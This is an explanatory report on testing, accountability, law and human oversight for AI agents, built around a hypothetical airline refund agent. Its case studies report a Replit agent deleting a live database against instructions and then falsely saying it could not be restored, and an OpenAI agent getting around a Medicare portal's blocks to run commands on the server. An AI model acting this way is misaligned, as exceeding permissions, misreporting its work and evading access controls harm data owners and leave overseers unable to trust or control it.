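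Monitoring also detects errors after they happen, so it can't replace a limit that blocks a bad payment. It can reduce repeats if someone can suspend the agent quickly, and good records help repair the damage. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the OCC's suggestions for correcting an error, which are to identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and have someone independent verify that the work is complete. If the agent used last year's fare rules for a month, the airline can follow these steps only if it logged which rules each refund used.

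### Rules for banks and medical devices

From 2011, the main US guidance for banks on validating models was SR 11-7, which many discussions of AI validation still cite. The Federal Reserve, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text still covers testing during development, checking whether a model's concept is sound, comparing its outputs with outcomes, monitoring it, and assigning clear responsibilities. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduces the guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says the guidance sets no enforceable standards, so a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The agencies said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including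 agents.

Even without the exclusion, the guidance would fit an agent poorly. It defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A credit model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and the bank can later compare those estimates with actual defaults. A refund agent produces a series of actions, and checking only that it refunded the correct amounts would miss a skipped identity check. The general advice to test, monitor and assign responsibility still makes sense, but the bank has to work out what to compare.

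The OCC filled part of the gap in November with its framework on "super intelligence". Steptoe reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary, or when updates, prompts or third parties change its behaviour. The framework also gives examiners four illustrative risk tiers and seven factors for choosing between them: the consequences of a decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance.

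According to Legal 500, the OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in the critical tier and customer communications that an agent initiates in the high tier. If a bank used an agent like the airline's to refund card charges, the agent's tier could rise when it went from proposing refunds to paying them, even if the model stayed the same. The framework contains no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It gives examiners topics to raise but doesn't specify what success rate or how many tests would be enough. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators were already asking banks what limits their agents have, how people approve the agents' actions and how the bank can shut the agents down.

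The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific process for changes to medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, but its broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

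Such a plan suits a program that looks for tumours in scans, because the manufacturer controls the training, knows what is changing and can state the pass mark beforehand. The manufacturer can commit to retraining the program on images from new scanners and releasing the new version only if it passes a fixed test.

All three conditions hold less well when an agent is built on another company's model. The airline doesn't know what the provider will change in the next version, and a model that improves at programming may also behave differently with angry customers. A fixed test can cover only the behaviour someone thought to include. The airline could still use the idea internally. For example, it could agree in advance that it may adopt a new model version that passes the full set of tests, but that no update may raise the payment limit without a separate decision.

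Memory is harder to handle, because an agent that writes notes after every case changes a little each time, so there is no obvious time to retest it. The airline could create one by having the agent save its new notes to a separate file. Once a month, a clerk would delete the wrong or outdated notes, and the team would run the tests with the rest. The agent could use those notes only after the tests.

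## Assigning responsibility for what an agent does

An agent that has passed every test will still sometimes pay the wrong person, and someone then has to take responsibility. When the email classifier mislabels a message, a clerk still decides whether to pay, so the airline knows whose decision to examine. A mistake by the refund agent may result from decisions by half a dozen people in several companies, none of whom chose that particular payment.

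### Four questions about one refund

Suppose a stranger finds a customer's printed itinerary, poses as her, cancels her flight and asks for the 360-euro refund on a different card. The agent is still at the proposals stage, so it drafts the refund and a clerk approves it. The customer finds out at the airport. The agent never called the identity tool. A week earlier, a manager had adopted a new version of the model after a short retest that included no impostors. The clerk's screen showed the fare, the fee and the refund amount, but not whether the customer's identity had been checked or which card would receive the money.

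Asking who was "responsible" raises more than one question, though people often treat it as one. One question is what caused the harm, which is a technical matter. The team can investigate it by rerunning the case with the old model. If the agent then checks identity, the new version was a cause, along with the stranger's fraud and the gaps on the clerk's screen.

More people are involved when we ask who could have prevented the harm. The payment service could have refused any refund without a confirmed identity, and the manager could have run the impostor tests.

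Before holding someone morally answerable for a harm they could have prevented, we usually also ask whether they knew, or should have known, about the danger and had a real choice. The manager knew that a new model needs impostor tests and skipped them, while the clerk had no way to see that anything was wrong.

The party legally required to pay may have done nothing wrong. The customer's contract is with the airline, so she will normally claim from the airline, which can then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

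| Party | What it controlled | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, and when versions change | Its own tests of the model | The airline's rules and, usually, its refunds |
| Harness builder | Prompts, automatic checks and logging | Trajectories, if the airline shares them | How the next model version would behave |
| Tool supplier | Which requests the payment service accepts | Each payment request | The conversation behind the request |
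| Airline | Permissions, tests, and the clerk's screen and workload | Its own records of every case | How the provider trained the model |
| Approving clerk | This one approval | Fare, fee and amount | The identity check and the card |
| Customer | Her itinerary | Nothing until the airport | Everything else |

Benthall and Clark make whoever designs the application responsible for checking the model's performance for as long as the system runs, because the provider can change the model.

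When several parties could have prevented a harm, it helps to compare what prevention would have cost each of them. A well-known rule from a US case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, treats failing to take a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose impostors would otherwise receive 100 refunds a year, averaging 200 euros, so the expected loss is 20,000 euros (all illustrative). Giving clerks two more minutes for each of 100,000 proposals would take 3,333 hours and cost about 100,000 euros at 30 euros an hour. Making the payment service demand the identity tool's confirmation might cost 5,000 euros once. By this rule the airline should have changed the payment service, and it would be unreasonable to blame the clerk for not looking longer. The calculation leaves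 out the customer stranded at the airport, which strengthens the case for the cheap precaution.

### Many hands

A similar problem arises in government. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands.

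Thompson considered two common solutions, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible. He found both unsatisfactory because they don't account for what individuals did and could have done. He preferred to judge each official by their own contribution, knowledge and freedom to act, and he examined the usual excuses one at a time. For instance, he rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because the official still did it.

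By this standard, the clerk's ignorance is a good excuse, because the airline designed the screen that hid the facts. The manager would have found out by running the tests, so not knowing is a poor excuse.

Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* and named three further obstacles. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership while disclaiming liability for what they sell. All three have counterparts with agents. For example, "language models are random" can serve as an excuse, as "all software has bugs" did. Nobody can bring the error rate to zero, but a known error rate is a reason to set a payment limit, so it doesn't excuse an airline that set none.

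She also wanted to keep accountability separate from liability to pay. An airline can send the customer 360 euros within a day and never work out why the agent skipped the identity check, so the next customer is no safer.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) made the more radical claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the actions of machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine can do this, and so can an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that learns from its surroundings may act on rules that neither of them wrote or can predict, which leaves nobody with enough control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

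In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) replied that responsibility has several forms, so showing that one is missing doesn't show that all of them are. We can ask whether an act reflects someone's character, whether someone can give reasons for it, and whether someone should face consequences. Our practices are flexible enough to direct these questions at different people. In his view, we can even direct some responses at the machine, such as correcting it or restricting what it may do.

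Long runs make Matthias's worry more plausible in some ways. A person approves an agent once and it then makes thousands of decisions, so the person's choice is far removed from any particular act. The harm may also come from a series of steps that each look permissible, so that no employee would have seen one to object to. The two payments of 450 euros that together avoid a 500-euro limit are an example.

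But running many cases also weakens the argument from unpredictability. In the earlier example of an agent that makes about 100 serious errors a year, the manager can't predict which customers will suffer, but can be almost certain that some will. Whoever releases the agent is therefore making an ordinary decision about a known risk. The agent also leaves a trajectory, which is often a better record than a human clerk's memory.

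The responsibility gap seems most plausible when an agent takes a kind of action that nobody had reason to expect. Even then, the airline decided what the agent could access, and a team that can't predict an agent's behaviour has a reason to restrict its permissions. Tigard's reply therefore looks right for refunds, though flexible practices that nearly always let us blame somebody may also lead us to blame the wrong person.

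### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to fly it by hand. Accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' errors. She pointed out that automation had left pilots with little practice at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

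The refund clerk is in a similar position, because only the clerk's name is in the approval log. Reviewers miss errors for reasons they don't control, such as incomplete information and too little time, so the name is weak evidence that the clerk was at fault.

Alenezi makes the popular argument that accountability is moving from authorship to ownership of the outcome: an engineer may delegate the first version of some work to an agent but still owns the final review. This is reasonable for someone who can change the agent, delay its release or refuse to use it. Applying it to a clerk who can do none of those things would create a moral crumple zone, where the clerk takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

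### A grieving passenger and a chatbot

The best-known legal decision in this area concerns an airline refund. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time. The airline refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

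*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

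Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another.

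The ruling has less weight than its fame suggests. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on terms in its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company that produced a clear clause might do better. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, regards the decision as a small step from earlier cases on liability for automated tools that follow a fixed program.

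The tribunal knew almost nothing about how the chatbot worked. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it didn't say what reasonable care would have involved. An airline that had run thousands of tests could argue that it had taken care and the error was bad luck. Nobody knows whether that argument would succeed, but the airline could make it only if it had kept the test results. Air Canada's chatbot only gave Moffatt information. An agent that sends money to the wrong card has acted for the airline, so blaming the chatbot would be an even weaker defence.

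### Rules for suppliers and users

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A deployer of such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The provider and the companies that supply its tools and components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

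A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies such a system substantially, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An airline that adapts an agent it bought may therefore become the provider in place of the seller.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk anyway, because airline refunds aren't on the list. But it does fall under a lighter duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

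The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link under certain conditions. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the whole product.

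This sounds well suited to an agent with many suppliers, but the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the customer who lost 360 euros would need another legal basis for her claim.

Under California's AB 316, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law therefore rules out a version of Air Canada's argument, but the airline, the harness builder and the model provider can still dispute how much of the fault is theirs.

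Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. Of these texts, it most directly addresses the airline's practical problem, but following it is voluntary.

| Text | Does it bind? | Effect on the refund agent |
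|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Only the two parties; other courts may find it persuasive | Suggests the airline answers for what the agent tells customers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably none |
| EU AI Act, telling people they are dealing with an AI | Yes | Applies |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through each member state's law | Doesn't cover a lost refund |
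| California's AB 316 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Removes one defence in California cases |
| Singapore's framework | No | A useful checklist |

None of the binding texts specifies how to divide the cost of a wrong refund among the airline's suppliers. That mostly depends on the airline's contracts, so the airline should agree on the division with its suppliers before the first dispute. It could ask the harness builder to pay for refunds that bypass a check the builder promised to enforce. Getting a large model provider to accept similar terms will be harder, which is the problem Nissenbaum describes as ownership without liability.

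### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him the data couldn't be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it himself.

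The immediate cause was a destructive command that the agent ran against instructions. Lemkin could have avoided the harm by keeping real data out of an experiment or making his own backup. But Replit supplied the harness and hosted the database, so it could have blocked the agent from reaching live data during development work. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, said the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

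Lemkin also got the agent to explain itself, and news reports widely quoted its contrite confession. The confession isn't good evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it's true. The agent also can't compensate anyone. Masad's answer was more useful because he could change the product.

Replit offered Lemkin a refund, and the dispute doesn't seem to have reached a court. Because Lemkin recovered his data, the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a permanent loss. The agent's false report that nothing could be restored is the more worrying part for an airline. A clerk who believed a similar report might not try to recall a wrong payment while the bank could still stop it.

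### The Medicare portal

The Australian case involved a more serious kind of act but did little direct damage. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency in charge of the public health insurance scheme.

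Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around them. OpenAI later explained that the model had got the server to run instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

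Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November show that the news travelled slowly. Dates and times here are Australian, which is why some reports date the breach to 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing "billions" of agent runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
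| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it |

OpenAI built the model, ran the agent and held the record of what it did, so nobody has to divide the blame between a provider and a deployer. Services Australia also contributed, because its dated portal had the vulnerability. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

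OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". That is relevant to whether the company meant to break in, but doesn't settle whether it took enough care. Somebody decided to run an agent with weaker safeguards and access to the live internet. People can disagree about how foreseeable the break-in was in June, since the best-known incidents of this kind became public only in July.

The delay is easier to judge because people caused it, not an unpredictable machine. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but took another 29 days to email a general inbox. The government's own nine-day delay was also a human failure, though a shorter one. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response.

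OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to report such breaches, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

It is also unclear whether the access was a crime. ABC News reports that nobody has established whether it broke any Australian law, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, states that it broke none. In the same HeadTopics report, however, the police say only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Unauthorised-access offences commonly require that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did. This is the closest either case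 comes to Matthias's gap, and it is a gap in criminal law, which legislators can change.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it didn't release the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one option, a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors wouldn't need to find an employee who intended the harm, but they would need to show what reasonable steps were, so a developer's tests and monitoring could become evidence in court. The proposed wording covers companies that develop models, so it might not cover an airline that gives another company's model access to payments.

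Very little of this is binding yet. Albanese described mandatory reporting as part of the package, but the recommendation only asks the government to "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report quickly. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties. That seems sensible, because a company that expects the same punishment whether or not it reports has a reason to stay quiet about a breach nobody else has noticed.

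### A responsibility table for the refund agent

The airline can avoid some of these arguments by naming an owner for each decision before anything goes wrong. The owner should be someone who can change the outcome, which rules out the agent and often the clerk. The roles below are examples.

| Decision | Owner | Record kept | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a new model version | Engineering lead | Full test results for that version, including impostor cases | Release manager, by keeping the old version or allowing proposals only |
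| Change a tool or its description | Head of the team that runs the tool | The old and new text, and results on recorded cases | Engineering lead |
| Change the fare rules | Pricing manager | Each rule with its start date, and the version each refund used | Finance director |
| Raise the payment limit | Release manager | Signed decision and the evidence for it | Fraud lead beforehand; any clerk on duty afterwards |
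| Let the agent pay within its limit | Release manager | Trajectory, identity confirmation and the payment provider's log | The payment service automatically; any clerk on duty |
| Approve a proposed refund | Clerk, for what the screen shows | A copy of the screen and the time spent | The clerk, by refusing |
| Set the clerks' screen and workload | Head of support | Catch rates from planted errors | Fraud lead |
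| Repay a customer after a mistake | Head of support | The claim, the decision and the date | Nobody may delay it to argue with a supplier |
| Report an incident | Data protection officer | When staff first knew and whom they told | Nobody; lawyers may correct the text but not hold it back |

In the impostor case, the engineering lead and the release manager would have to explain why the new model went live without impostor tests, and the head of support would have to explain the screen. The clerk would have to explain only the fare, the fee and the amount, which were all correct.

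The last row matters because the agent can reveal personal data. EU data protection law generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An airline that took 29 days, as OpenAI did, would be far too late. The airline also needs an inbox for outside warnings and someone to check it, including at weekends.

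A table like this can easily go unused, so the airline should test it with a drill. On a Saturday night, a tester could plant a fake refund to an impostor, with the payment blocked, and measure how long it takes someone to notice and suspend the agent. If the clerk on duty lacks permission to suspend it, the airline has to grant that permission or remove the clerk from the table's last column.

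## The expertise a team needs

Naming an owner for each decision helps only if the owner knows how to make it. The airline's head of support, for example, could take charge of the clerks' screen without knowing how to find out which errors clerks miss on it. This was hardly a problem for the email classifier, because a clerk who knew the fare rules could label the emails, and a data scientist could train the model and calculate its error rate. The refund agent requires more kinds of work, and few people are good at all of them.

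### What each task takes

| Field | Task | Knowledge | An error the team might make without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline's own staff | Write the rules and check the answer key | Fares, exceptions, and how clerks apply them | Marking a refund on a "non-refundable" ticket as wrong when the airline itself cancelled the flight |
| Software and test engineering | Build the harness, test environment and logs | How programs fail and how to reproduce a failure | Rerunning every crashed case automatically, so crashes never lower the score |
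| Statistics | Plan the runs and interpret the results | Sampling and uncertainty | Ending a comparison the moment the new version pulls ahead |
| Measurement theory | Decide what a score should stand for | How to define and check an abstract quantity | Using customer ratings to measure correctness, which favours an agent that overpays |
| Security | Attack the agent before strangers do | Attackers' methods and motives | Testing hostile text in booking remarks but not in uploaded receipts |
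| Safety engineering | Look for harm across the whole system | How people and machines control one another | Letting a clerk and the agent both pay the same refund |
| Human factors | Design and test the clerks' review | Attention, workload and trust in machines | Making approval one click and rejection a long form |
| Law and compliance | Set limits on data and on promises to customers | Consumer, contract and data protection law | Keeping customers' medical details in the logs indefinitely |
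| Operations | Run, monitor and suspend the live agent | Alerts, staffing and recovery | Learning in an emergency that suspending the agent also locks clerks out of the payment service |

One person may cover several of these fields. An engineer who has run payment systems for ten years probably knows software, operations and a fair amount of security, but is much less likely to know when clerks waive fees.

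The airline's own staff are the easiest to leave out, because they don't build software. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents, includes some tasks about clinical trials. A "protocol deviation" is minor, but a "protocol violation" may force a patient to withdraw. The tested agents confused the two terms and recommended the wrong actions. A tester with no experience of trials could easily have accepted those answers.

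Much of this knowledge isn't written down. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering. One explained that he has to ask a developer why a piece of code looks the way it does, "but the model has no way to ask". An airline's clerks may likewise share an unwritten understanding of which delays deserve an apology and which deserve money. Before it writes the specification, the team could ask the clerks which cases they argue about. It would learn more that way than by sending them 500 finished transcripts to label, because the labels would leave out some of what the clerks know.

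### What does a hardship score measure?

The specification tells the refund agent to hand cases of bereavement and serious illness to a person. Suppose the airline wants a single number for how well the agent handles hardship, and a test gives 94%. A statistician can calculate the margin of error but can't say whether the number measures how well the agent handles hardship. Social scientists often face this problem because they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology. A measure has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure.

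Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the same kind. They adapt a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by "handling hardship well". The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects that concept to observable things. Measurement instruments are the procedures and programs that collect the observations, and measurements are the resulting numbers.

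The airline might define good handling by three kinds of mistake: never handing over a hardship case, handing it over only after refusing the refund, and handing over a case without a listed reason. It would also have to say how the mistakes combine, for instance by failing any case that contains one. It could then detect the mistakes with a program that checks the order of events and an LLM judge with written guidelines for recognising hardship.

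Wallach and colleagues write that machine learning researchers often seem to go straight from a vague concept to a tool for measuring it. The researchers still decide what the concept means, but those decisions end up in code or a judge's prompt, where the head of support is unlikely to see them. With a written definition, clerks can object, before anyone builds the test, that "serious illness" should include the illness of a customer's child.

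Their main example is a measure of text that demeans social groups, which counts patterns such as comparing a group to an animal. A colleague might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs. Disabled people might point out that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning. An auditor might find a bug that leaves one of the counts out of the total. Running the test more often wouldn't reveal any of these problems. The first two require changes to the definition, and the third requires a fix to the instrument.

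The framework includes seven ways to question a measure. The right-hand column applies them to the hardship score.

| Kind of validity | Question | A check the airline could make |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | Show the definition to clerks and customers |
| Content | Does it cover the concept, and only that? | Ask people who handle hardship cases what is missing |
| Convergent | Does it agree with a trusted measure of the same thing? | Compare the scores with experienced clerks' ratings |
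| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | See whether the scores merely follow politeness |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | Score human cases, where experienced clerks should beat trainees |
| Predictive | Does it predict related events? | See whether low scores are followed by complaints |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Watch for an agent that hands over everyone who sounds upset |

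Suppose the judge's scores on 200 transcripts have a correlation of 0.8 with the politeness of the agent's messages and 0.3 with experienced clerks' ratings of the handovers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. (These numbers and all those for the refund agent below are illustrative.) The scores would then mostly measure politeness, and a team that trusted them might spend a month making the agent's messages more polite.

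Wallach and colleagues argue that checking an instrument against labelled data tests only one narrow kind of validity. They say teams that have no time to work with social scientists can still use the framework, although outside experts are worth consulting when the stakes are high. Consulting them helps most when a team is defining the concept it wants to measure and when it is questioning the finished measure.

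Their paper offers an argument with examples, but no experiment showing that tests designed this way catch more problems. They also concede that nobody can say exactly how much validity is enough. Using all seven checks on every score would be excessive. The airline can see in the log whether an identity check came before a payment, so it can save the effort for contested ideas such as hardship or a clear explanation.

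### When every part works and the customer gets two refunds

Hazard analysis that examines one part at a time can miss accidents in which every part works correctly. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed to find such accidents. According to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), it examines the whole system, including its human operators. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) traces the method to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and describes its four steps.

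The first step is to name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the airline, one loss is paying a refund twice, and a matching hazard is that two parties can refund the same booking at once.

In the second step, the team draws a diagram showing who instructs whom and what information comes back. The agent and the clerks can both instruct the payment service, and a clerk can also suspend the agent. Clerks see a list of unpaid refunds that updates every ten minutes.

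In the third step, the team checks each instruction for four ways it could be unsafe. They find problems even with the instruction to suspend the agent, which is itself a safety measure.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Suspending the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent keeps paying impostors all weekend |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | A clerk suspends the agent while a payment is still unconfirmed, then pays the refund by hand |
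| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It takes effect only after a queue of wrong payments has gone out |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | It expires at midnight, before anyone has fixed the fault |

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. In the second row, the agent sends a payment at 2:01 and the clerk suspends it at 2:02, before the payment service has confirmed. The list still shows the refund as unpaid, so the clerk pays it. The agent paid the right amount, the clerk followed the procedure for a suspended agent, and the payment service carried out two valid requests. The unique key that stops the agent from paying twice doesn't help, because the clerk's request has a different key.

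Because of this scenario, the team adds a requirement that the payment service must refuse another payment on a booking while any earlier one is unconfirmed. Under STPA, the team links each requirement to the hazard and loss it is meant to prevent. If a colleague later wants to remove the rule because it slows clerks down, they can follow the link to see what could go wrong.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software in which a language model helps engineers with safety analysis. It treats the model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as parts that control one another. The hazards it finds include a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. The airline could analyse its own testing tools, including the LLM judge, in the same way.

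STPA doesn't estimate how often a harm will occur, so the airline still has to run tests. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* also warns that the analysis becomes complex for modern systems and that experts' opinions can make it inconsistent or biased. The quality of the analysis depends heavily on who takes part. Without a clerk, the others may not know that the list of unpaid refunds is ten minutes out of date.

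### Clerks who trust the agent too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a clerk overlooks an absent identity check because no warning appeared. A commission error is giving up a correct judgement because the machine suggests a wrong one, as when a clerk correctly works out a refund of 360 euros and then changes it to the agent's 420.

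The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. This is a reason for the airline to make rejecting a proposal as quick as approving it. The report also notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so it seems sensible to show new clerks some of the agent's mistakes in their first week.

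A better interface doesn't always help people check an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small errors with large effects when shown a long display of the agent's steps and summaries. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

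Those results come from question-answering tasks, so a refund screen might do better. They still show why an airline shouldn't choose a screen by asking clerks which one they prefer. Speed and confidence both rose in the study, so a manager who measured only those would have considered the result a success.

Planting errors shows what clerks miss, and a small change to the test can separate commission errors from the rest. Clerks first work out each refund alone and record an amount. They then see the agent's proposal, which is deliberately wrong in 40 cases. Suppose they had the right amount in 38 of those cases but switched to the agent's wrong amount in 9 of the 38. Their commission error rate is then about 24%. The other two cases don't count because the clerks had no correct answer to abandon.

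*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* uses the same design on agents instead of people. An agent answered a question about a medical image, received a false finding and answered again. Agents gave up correct answers far more often when the false finding appeared as a quotation from a radiologist than when a tool returned it. The study is a pilot, and it can't separate the effect of the named source from the effect of the format, since the quotation was prose and the tool's result was structured data. But it suggests that replacing the clerk with a second agent could introduce a similar weakness.

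Long-term effects are harder to test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that reviewers may gradually lose the skills they need to judge the work. At the airline, a clerk who hasn't calculated a refund for a year may no longer notice a wrong one. Handling some cases without the agent each week would keep clerks in practice.

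*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, concludes that human review is a control that itself needs validation. Of the sources it analysed, 80% dealt with human interaction and governance, and 46% with tool use. Despite this attention, good field evidence is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is conceptual or tests people on artificial tasks.

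### What people who build agents report

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. Sixteen said that AI tools had made writing code faster, and none said the tools had made it slower. Requirements, coordination and deployment took as long as before, so they became a larger part of the job. Reviewing generated code and evaluating agents' behaviour added new work. Several interviewees described evaluation as the hardest and most expensive part of building an agent, and 18 said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good.

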